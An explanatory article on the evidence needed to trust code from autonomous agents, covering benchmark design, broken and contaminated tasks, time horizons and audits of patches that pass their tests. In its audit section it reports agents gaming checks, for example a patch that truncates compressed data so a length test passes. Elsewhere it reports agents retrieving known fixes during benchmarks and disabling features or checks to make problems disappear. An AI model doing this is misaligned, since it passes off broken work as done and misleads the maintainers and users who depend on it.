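# What evidence is needed to trust code written by autonomous agents

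## What does it mean to trust a code change?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository (the store of a program's files and their history), edits those files, runs commands and returns a finished set of edits, called a patch, with little or no human help. To trust a patch is to let it into a program that other people use, because some evidence suggests that it is right. That evidence may be a benchmark score, a run of tests, the agent's own report, a reviewer's opinion, a mathematical proof or the record of what happened after release. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can establish.

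Most teams once had little need to think about the differences, because writing code took longer than checking it. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that experienced engineers used to need less time to read a change than their junior colleagues needed to write it, so review kept up without planning. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, so becoming confident that a change is right takes longer than writing it.

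Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and described an experiment that shows how much agents can now do. One of its engineers asked the model to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents working under its direction), which worked day and night for eight days writing, testing and reviewing code. The finished system boots on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core program that runs the machine), an installer, a login screen, windows, permanent file storage, and drivers for the network, keyboard and disk.

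This is strong evidence of ability, because an operating system doesn't start up by luck: many parts have to work together before anything appears on the screen. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic in which Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. For about $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

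A successful boot does not show that a small clinic could safely keep its patient records on the new operating system. The clinic would still need to know whether a file survives if the power fails while it is being saved, whether the login screen keeps anybody out, and whether the drivers work on a second model of laptop. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had published neither an installable copy nor the source code, so outsiders could not judge how clean or secure the code was, or even tell which programming language the agents had used. None of this counts against the experiment, since Anthropic called the system a prototype and had not released it.

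Another AI-written operating system, Vib-OS, did worse in outside testing than its feature list suggested. CNews says it boots, has Mac-style windows and can run games. A YouTuber called Tirimid then put it through a regular set of nine tests, and it passed five. Tom's Hardware's *AI vibe-coded operating system is so bad it can't even run Doom* reports that Vib-OS could not connect to the internet and that its "browser" was an image viewer. The developer objected that Tirimid had used the version for ordinary PC processors, which the project's own notes described as buggy. Both sides may be right, and a prospective user would want to know which features work on which machines.

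### Two kinds of claim

Capability evidence shows how often an agent succeeds on some set of tasks. It supports claims about the agent, such as "This agent solves 80% of such tasks." A claim about one piece of work, such as "This patch does what the user asked for and breaks nothing," needs change-level evidence, which comes from examining or running that patch.

People easily go from trusting an author to trusting the author's code change, because with human colleagues this is often reasonable. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* quotes a Shopify engineer who can tell Fable 5.2 to go ahead with a plan and trust it to finish with little intervention. That trust is a sensible basis for assigning work to the model, but it doesn't show whether a particular patch is sound.

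A success rate gives only a starting probability. If 80 patches in 100 are right, then 20 are wrong, and the figure contains nothing that would tell the two groups apart. It is also an average over particular tasks, which may be easier or harder than the one at hand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, lists a score of 69.9% on one coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, and 49.1% on another, FrontierCode 2.0. A user with a bug to fix has no obvious way of knowing which set of tasks the bug resembles. (How benchmarks arrive at such scores, and how far to believe them, is a further difficulty.)

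### From request to release

Most agent work is far smaller than an operating system. It is one change to an existing program, and it follows a fairly standard process.

An agent's code change begins with a request, often an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The agent searches the repository for the relevant code, edits it, runs the program's tests, reads the failures and edits again. This loop may last minutes or days. When it ends, the agent returns the patch, usually with a plain-language summary of what it did and why.

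The agent or its user submits the patch as a pull request, a proposal for others to review and accept. On many projects, a server then runs the full set of tests automatically. A reviewer reads the edits, normally as a "diff" that marks added and removed lines, and may send the patch back. If all goes well, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges the patch into the main version of the program. The project later releases that version and users start to run it. If the patch did damage, they report bugs and someone has to repair or undo the change.

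Mistakes do more harm the later they are caught. A bad patch wastes a little computing time if the agent's own test run exposes it, and part of an afternoon if a reviewer stops it. After release, it harms users, who sometimes lose data. Some projects also skip some of these steps. A person working alone may merge an agent's patch a minute after it arrives, without anyone else looking at it.

### A patch that looks right

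Django is a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python. To find database records in which a field is empty, a programmer can write a condition that ends in `__isnull` and set it to `True`. Setting it to `False` finds the records in which the field is not empty. No other value makes sense here, so someone asked for a change that would make Django reject anything except these two "boolean" values.

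An agent produced a patch for this request, which Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, use as an example in a study of AI reviewers. The core of it is a guard. In simplified form:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError
```

Here `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied. If that value is the word "yes", Python compares it with `True` and then `False`, finds no match, and raises an error, so the guard works in this case.

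The number 1 passes the membership test, because the test checks for equality and Python treats booleans as a kind of integer, so `1 == True`. Zero passes too, since it equals `False`. A guard that checked the value's type with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)` would have rejected both.

Almost everything a reader can see suggests that the patch is correct. It edits the right place, adds an explicit guard, and includes a test the agent wrote for the new behaviour. Yet the official test, which the agent had not seen, still fails. The practical harm is slight, because a query with 1 in it would most likely behave as if the programmer had written `True`. But the user asked for an error on any non-boolean value, which includes 1.

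No success rate, however high, would have revealed this fault. Testing the patch with the number 1 reveals it immediately, but someone has to think of testing that number.

### What there is to trust

The Django patch does not behave as requested, which is the first thing most people check. Even a patch that behaves as requested can cause other problems for its users.

A code change can cause a regression, which is damage to something that worked before. Willison (2026) relays an extreme case from a game developer who asked the model GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working because the agent had gone through the whole product and "made the insecure things secure by turning them off", which removed the holes only in a narrow sense. It left a note to turn each feature on again later.

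Code can be insecure even when every feature works. For example, a patch may add a search box that returns correct results but inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. A test that searches for "blue shoes" won't reveal this flaw.

Maintainability is how easily people can read and change the code afterwards. How much it matters depends on the project. Osmani contrasts a throwaway prototype, which its author might rewrite next week, with a codebase that a team must understand together and maintain for years. A tangled patch that works is good enough for the prototype, but in the team's codebase it would keep making later work harder.

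A trustworthy change also stays within the request. An agent asked to correct a date format may rename some functions and upgrade a library as well. Even if these edits are improvements, somebody has to check work that nobody requested, and the upgrade can easily cause a regression.

Evidence about one of these qualities may be no evidence about another. This is easy to miss because a user, a security engineer and a maintainer can each say that the same patch "works" and mean something different.

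### Checks and their mistakes

A test runs code and compares its behavior with the expected behavior. Whatever determines the expected behavior is called the test oracle. It can be an expected result that someone wrote down, a reference program, a person looking at the screen, or a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. In the Django case, the oracle is the written expectation that the value 1 produces an error.

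A weak oracle can make a long list of passed tests nearly worthless. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, a post on Matt Suiche's website in the voice of an AI model, describes a kernel of about 5,100 lines that booted in an emulator and passed all fourteen of the self-tests it printed. The agent had built the kernel and its self-tests together, starting from an empty folder. At that stage the kernel could not load or run any outside program, and a reader could not have learned this from the fourteen passes. The post calls an AI-written kernel that nobody has yet verified "a booting artifact of unknown correctness". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) judges a test suite by the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject, which is a better measure than the number of tests.

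A check can accept a wrong patch, which is a false pass, or reject a right one, which is a false fail. The Django patch is a false pass if the only test tries the word "yes". Researchers often call such a patch "plausible", and *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) uses the term for patches that pass the tests but are incorrect. A false fail can occur when an agent writes a sound guard, but the test also requires an exact error message that wasn't in the request.

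Two rates describe how often these mistakes happen. The catch rate is the share of defective patches that a reviewer or check rejects, so rejecting 15 of 20 gives a catch rate of 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good patches rejected, so rejecting 8 of 80 gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who rejects every patch has a catch rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore recommends recording both the wrong patches that a check detects and the right ones that it keeps, along with the cases it leaves unresolved and the resources it uses.

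With these rates it is possible to work out what a check adds to a starting probability. Take the agent that is right 80% of the time, and put 100 of its patches through the check just described. The check rejects 15 of the 20 wrong patches and lets 5 through. It rejects 8 of the 80 right ones and lets 72 through. So 77 patches survive, of which 72 are right, and confidence in a surviving patch has risen from 80% to about 94%. In general, if *p* is the starting share of right patches, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of right patches among those that the check accepts is

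*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

Patches that pass the same check are much less trustworthy when fewer patches were right to begin with. If only 40 of the 100 patches are right, the check accepts 36 of those and 15 of the 60 wrong ones, so an accepted patch has about a 71% chance of being right.

The starting share can vary at least that much for a single model. In the main collection of Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 submitted 138 patches that changed code, and 53 of them (38%) were right. On a second set of tasks, in nine other programming languages, it submitted 38 patches, all of them right, and changed nothing in the other 40 cases. A reasonable starting figure for a new GPT-5.4 patch could therefore be 38% or close to 100%, depending on which set of tasks the new task resembles.

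## What does a benchmark score say about a coding agent?

A success rate such as GPT-5.4's 38% usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the results. Many coding benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench ("SWE" stands for "software engineering"), which appeared in 2023.

### How SWE-bench marks a patch

The builders of a SWE-bench task start with a problem that people have already solved. They take a resolved issue from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, along with the pull request that resolved it. The pull request supplies the reference solution, which is the human-written patch that the maintainers accepted, and the tests that came with it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring:

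1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code and returns a patch.
3. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other group passes on the old code and should go on passing, so a failure there points to a regression.
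4. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeds.

A nearly correct patch gets no credit, and nobody reads the code. The tests alone determine whether a patch counts as correct, and their author wrote them to check one particular patch, without needing to consider how someone else might solve the same problem.

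In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that all 500 are in Python and that most would take a human engineer less than an hour. The data company Scale AI released a harder successor in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes its 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average.

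Scores on the public tasks rose very quickly. GPT-5 led at the launch with 23.3%, and within eight months the best score was 80.3%.

In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that after the switch Anthropic's Claude Code scored 77 points running the model Fable 5, OpenAI's Codex scored 76 running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code scored 73 running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 65 before the switch because it did badly on SWE-Bench Pro, so it gained 11 points and rose to second place without any change to the agent.

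The entries in that index pair a model with a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its tools and manages the cycle of editing and testing. Epoch AI considers the scaffold as important to a SWE-bench Verified score as the model itself, so a team that runs the same model in a different scaffold may get different results.

### Broken tasks

OpenAI has audited both benchmarks. In February 2026 it reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because these were the hard tasks, but it amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Faulty tasks may have caused many of the remaining failures.

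OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. By early July it had audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, with 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

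The audit describes four faults. One is overly strict tests, which require details that the request never mentioned. For example, a task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never names. An agent that solves the problem but uses a different function name fails before any test runs.

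Some task descriptions leave out whole requirements. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the same function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. A description can also be misleading. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

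Strict tests, missing requirements and misleading requests mostly cause false fails, so they make agents look worse than they are. Low-coverage tests cause false passes, because they check only part of the requested feature and an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put it at 4.1%. This fault is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a patch. Other studies have measured it by re-examining patches that passed.

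If low coverage accounts for 9.4 points of the engineers' 34.1%, then about a quarter of all tasks have faults that tend to cause correct work to be rejected. An agent that only followed each request as written would struggle to score much above 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Good guesses about a project's conventions could explain some of the difference, but agents also had other ways to find out what the hidden tests required.

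OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Answers the model has already seen

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. The risk is high for SWE-bench because its problems come from public repositories that many AI companies train on.

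OpenAI tested SWE-bench Verified for contamination by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. The three models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions from memory. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID, returned the problem and the exact change that solved it.

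Memory is especially helpful when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the request did not explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. An equally skilled programmer without that memory would probably have failed.

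Scale AI tried to avoid contamination in SWE-Bench Pro by choosing public code whose licences discourage companies from training on it, and by adding private code from startups. OpenAI found much less contamination in this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

But an agent can also look up the answer while it works. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports on a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

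The drop is smaller than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the agent lost only 14 points without them. If it kept all its other successes, it could solve roughly three quarters of the retrieved cases unaided. A sensible programmer would also look for an existing fix, but that doesn't help with a bug nobody has fixed yet.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

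METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length is the time a human would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent may take much less time than the human.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

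A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

The reason is that success declines slowly as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the 50% horizon, and *b* a number for how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *b* is about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by only a third. Going the other way, the odds have to rise from 1:1 to 4:1 to get from 50% to 80%, and that takes more than three halvings of the task's length.

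On the same curve, the horizon for 99% reliability would be about seven seconds. That estimate is too far from the data to take literally, and METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can do as reliably as most people want from software.

Both horizons have since grown a great deal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. These figures come from different task sets, so they can't be compared directly as the two horizons for Opus 4.5 can.

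Individual horizons are also quite uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Human times for long tasks are often guesses too. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its older set. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

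Time horizons are also a less regular measure than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Unlike ordinary work, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly described, and its human testers are new to the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

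Naam calculates from such company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. An expert who knows the code may finish in a tenth of the time a METR tester needs, so the same task counts as much shorter when the expert is timed. Naam acknowledges this but finds gaps of more than thirtyfold between the company figures and horizons extrapolated from METR's data, though the extrapolation is itself somewhat uncertain. Still, a team would be unwise to assume that a four-hour horizon applies to tasks that take its own developers four hours.

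### Would it succeed again?

An average can also hide how consistent an agent is. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each run, and runs are independent. The chance that all *k* runs fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that every run succeeds is *p*ᵏ.

If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each run, then over five independent runs it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these three figures for the same agent.

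The 99.97% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five patches is right. A benchmark's hidden tests show this, but a user with five different patches for a new bug has no such tests and may pick a wrong one.

Real agents are more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon, which was then a little over two hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, at least one of five runs succeeds on 66% of all the tasks, and all five succeed on 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average success rate, but at least one of five runs would succeed on 97% of the tasks, and all five would succeed on 3%.

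This makes repetition less helpful than the formulas suggest. If GPT-5 always fails a task, a fifth attempt produces another wrong patch. If the wrong patches resemble one another, their similarity may even look like evidence that they are correct.

Engineers at Meta found a similar pattern when they ran coding agents three times on each task with the same settings (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmark Factory*). Up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, which is a lot of instability for anyone who sees only one run. But if an agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, two runs would disagree on about 32% of them. The observed rate is lower, so much of an agent's success and failure seems to depend on the task and would recur in another run.

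### Using a score on other code

Scores often fall on unfamiliar code. In Scale AI's tests, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but 14.9% on tasks from startups' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 fell less, from 22.7% to 17.8%, and so ranked above GPT-5 on the private code.

A company can reduce this problem by building a benchmark from its own past work, as Shahidi and colleagues did for five groups of developers at Meta. Each task gives the agent the title and summary of a real code change, and a language model compares the agent's patch with the one Meta's developers merged. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. With about 550 tasks, that difference is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in one of the five groups, but that group had only 42 tasks.

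The ranking was more dependable than the scores. On two related benchmarks, a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Engineers checked 58 verdicts from the main benchmarks and found five errors. All five were fails that should have been passes, again because the description left out details of the original change.

A benchmark is good evidence for choosing between two agents, particularly if its tasks resemble the work the agents will do. It can also supply a rough starting probability that a patch is right. If a team at Meta starts from 65.8% and applies the check from the earlier example, which catches 75% of wrong patches and rejects 10% of right ones, a patch that passes has about an 87% chance of being right. Starting from GPT-5's 14.9% on private code, a patch that passes the same check would have about a 39%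 chance.

Even these figures depend on the benchmark's definition of "right", which is passing its tests. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. A benchmark score, like any success rate, also doesn't show which patches are wrong.

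## How often is a patch that passes its tests still wrong?

Although failing a fair test shows that a patch is wrong, passing one doesn't show that it is right, because the test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Guo and colleagues describe a Django case in which a newly written test failed on the old code and passed on both the agent's patch and the reference solution. But the test covered only part of what the fix had to do, and the patch failed on the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness.

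Several groups have measured how often patches that pass their tests are still wrong. Their estimates range from about 1% to more than 50%, depending on the tasks, how thoroughly the groups looked for faults, and who decided what counted as a fault.

### The gap between the tests and the request

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe the problem with three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest set contains the behaviour that the tests check. It lies inside the set of behaviour that the task requires, which in turn lies inside everything the reference solution does. If T₀ stands for the tests, P for the request, G for the reference solution and *B*(X) for the behaviour that X fixes, then

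*B*(T₀) ⊆ *B*(P) ⊆ *B*(G).

The earlier Django patch should reject any value except `True` and `False`. If the only test tries the word "yes", then rejecting "yes" belongs to the smallest set. Rejecting the number 1 belongs to the middle set but not the smallest, because the user asked for it but no test checks it. The exact wording of the reference solution's error message belongs only to the largest set, because the request didn't specify it.

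Any fault in a passing patch lies in *B*(P) ∖ *B*(T₀), the behaviour that the task requires but the tests don't check. A patch is still correct if it differs from the reference solution only in *B*(G) ∖ *B*(P), the reference behaviour that the task doesn't require, such as the wording of an error message. Telling these two regions apart is the main difficulty in every study of the question.

The nesting is also an assumption. Overly strict tests break it, and so does a reference solution that leaves part of the request undone.

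### An old problem

Automated program repair is an older field in which programs search for a patch that makes failing tests pass. Its researchers found long ago that such patches overfit, meaning that they suit the tests that selected them and not the requirement behind the tests. Most of the passing patches that Qi and colleagues examined in 2015 amounted to deleting the feature that misbehaved, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

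*Patch correctness in automated program repair* summarises other early results. Smith and colleagues judged patches with a separate set of tests that the repair programs were not given. Patches did better on these tests when the tests guiding the search were stronger. Patches by novice human programmers overfitted too. Long and Rinard found that, among the patches two repair programs could have produced, wrong ones that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A program that stops at the first patch to pass will probably stop at a wrong one unless it has some other way to favour correct patches.

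Language models can overfit in the same way. The same report describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed a set of machine-written tests, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the machine-written tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. Revision therefore increased the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Both models are old, and a current one might do better, but this kind of overfitting doesn't depend on the model being weak.

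### Auditing the passes

TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, audits patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An AI agent running on GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. It makes three copies of the repository: one with the patch, one with the reference solution and one unchanged. If a benchmark test passes on the unchanged copy, passing it is no evidence that the patch did what the user wanted.
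2. It splits the request into separate requirements and notes, for each, whether the tests cover it and whether the patch implements it.
3. It searches the patch for code that the tests never run, for signs that the code was written to suit the tests (such as a hard-coded answer), and for ordinary defects.
4. For each suspected fault it writes a new test and runs it on the patched copy and the reference copy.
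5. It reports a verdict and explains why the benchmark's tests missed the fault.

A second agent then compares each new test with the request and throws out any test that demands something the request doesn't.

Yao and colleagues call a test that passes all these checks a witness. It must meet three conditions: it checks something the task requires, the reference solution passes it, and the patch fails it. One witness is enough to show that a patch is wrong. Without the first condition, the audit could reject patches for harmless differences from the reference solution. Without the second, an agent could write a test with a mistaken expectation and count the patch as wrong for failing it.

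The audit covered 4,487 passing attempts by Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. It refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
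| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE supplied 80% of the refutations, so the overall rate of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. The rate across the other four benchmarks was 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from 28 attempts at two tasks, so it deserves little weight.

DeepSWE's poor result is surprising because its builders wrote the tests by hand and meant them to accept any implementation that works. Yao and colleagues rightly conclude that careful test design does not remove the problem, but their counts suggest that DeepSWE's tests are not unusually weak. If all attempts that failed the benchmark and all refuted attempts were wrong, DeepSWE had 4,628 wrong attempts, and its tests caught 3,388 of them, or 73%. The same calculation gives 75% for SkillsBench, 76% for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro,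 and 77% for SWE-Marathon.

On all five benchmarks, the tests let through about a quarter of the wrong patches and caught the other 75%, the same rate assumed in the earlier worked examples. DeepSWE's passes are less trustworthy mainly because agents got more of its tasks wrong. The calculation assumes that the audit is right and that no correct patch failed the tests. The second assumption is doubtful for SWE-Bench Pro, which has many broken tasks.

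### Two patches that passed

One DeepSWE task asks for a new kind of assignment in a scripting language, where `a[::-1] = b` should copy the values of `b` into the list `a` from back to front. An agent's patch copied the values one at a time straight into `a`. This worked in the official tests, which used only lists separate from `a`, as in `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`.

The patch failed on `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse the list. Starting from `[10, 20, 30]`, the patch first writes 10 into the last position. This overwrites the 30 before the patch has read it, so the final list is `[10, 20, 10]`. The patch should have copied the values before writing. A good human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

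The other patch is harder to excuse. Its task involved saving compressed snapshots, and the official test checked that the compressed data was shorter than a baseline. The agent's code compressed the data properly and then compared the lengths. If the result wasn't short enough, the code cut off the end to leave it one byte shorter than the baseline. A comment beside this line reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The remaining data is no longer a valid compressed file, so the snapshot is useless, but its length is fine. A test that tried to decompress the snapshot would have failed immediately. (How often models game their tests deliberately is a separate matter.)

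### Is the audit right?

AI agents made TestJack's judgements. Yao and colleagues discuss several cases in detail but don't report a sample of verdicts checked by people, so the audit's error rate is unknown. Anyone can rerun a witness and see it pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch, so the agents can't have invented the difference. They can only have been wrong about whether the request required the behaviour.

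Sometimes the request leaves the correct behavior unspecified. One DeepSWE task concerns a monitoring tool that can declare a website recovered after two successful checks in a row. The recovery notice includes a counter of successful checks, which could sensibly show 2 or have already reset to 0. The reference solution reports 0, and all seven patches that the audit examined report 2.

TestJack treats a requirement as ambiguous if the request doesn't state it and more than half of the models skip it, and no patch is refuted for missing an ambiguous requirement. Yao and colleagues found at least one such requirement in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The rule prevents patches from being refuted unfairly, but it also lets a real fault through if most models share it.

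Comparing TestJack with a cheaper version of it gives some idea of how stable the verdicts are. The cheaper version audits a few attempts at each task and reruns the resulting tests on all the others, at 15.4% of the full audit's cost. Yao and colleagues ran both on 2,931 passing attempts from DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. The full audit refuted 1,265 attempts and the cheaper version refuted 1,863, but the full audit confirmed only 49% of the cheaper version's refutations.

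It follows that both versions refuted about 31% of the attempts and at least one of them refuted about 75%. They agreed on 56% of attempts, which is poor for two versions of one system, since two unrelated methods with the same refutation rates would agree on 48% by chance. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear requests, because the cheaper version doesn't reassess whether a test is fair to each patch. The full audit may also have missed real faults, since it makes only a few attempts to find them in each patch. The 43.5% for DeepSWE could be much too high or much too low.

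A simpler experiment confirms that DeepSWE's tests can pass incomplete solutions. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of edits at a time from the reference solutions and ran the official tests on what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. The result doesn't rely on AI judgement, but it also doesn't show how often the tests pass faulty patches written by agents. Zhang and colleagues still rate DeepSWE's tests as the strongest they examined.

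### Four estimates for one benchmark

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches by three agents, all of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers ran all of each project's tests and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

They then used their own tool, PatchDiff, in which a language model writes tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference solution in some situation. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

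One patch whose correctness is undecided fixes a crash when Matplotlib, a plotting library, saves a figure to a file. After reloading, the figure lacks its "canvas", the object that draws it on the screen, but with the reference solution it has one. The bug report described only the crash, so it is unclear whether the missing canvas matters.

Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions. In one case, SymPy had a bug in one mode that made it reject real coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too.

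Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then reviewed by hand the cases where a patch and the reference solution differed. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. They also found that the program that reads the test logs could misread a result when a test's name and outcome were on different lines. Correcting that program exposed 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing. Across this benchmark and a smaller one, SWE-bench Lite, they found 345 wrong patches marked as passing.

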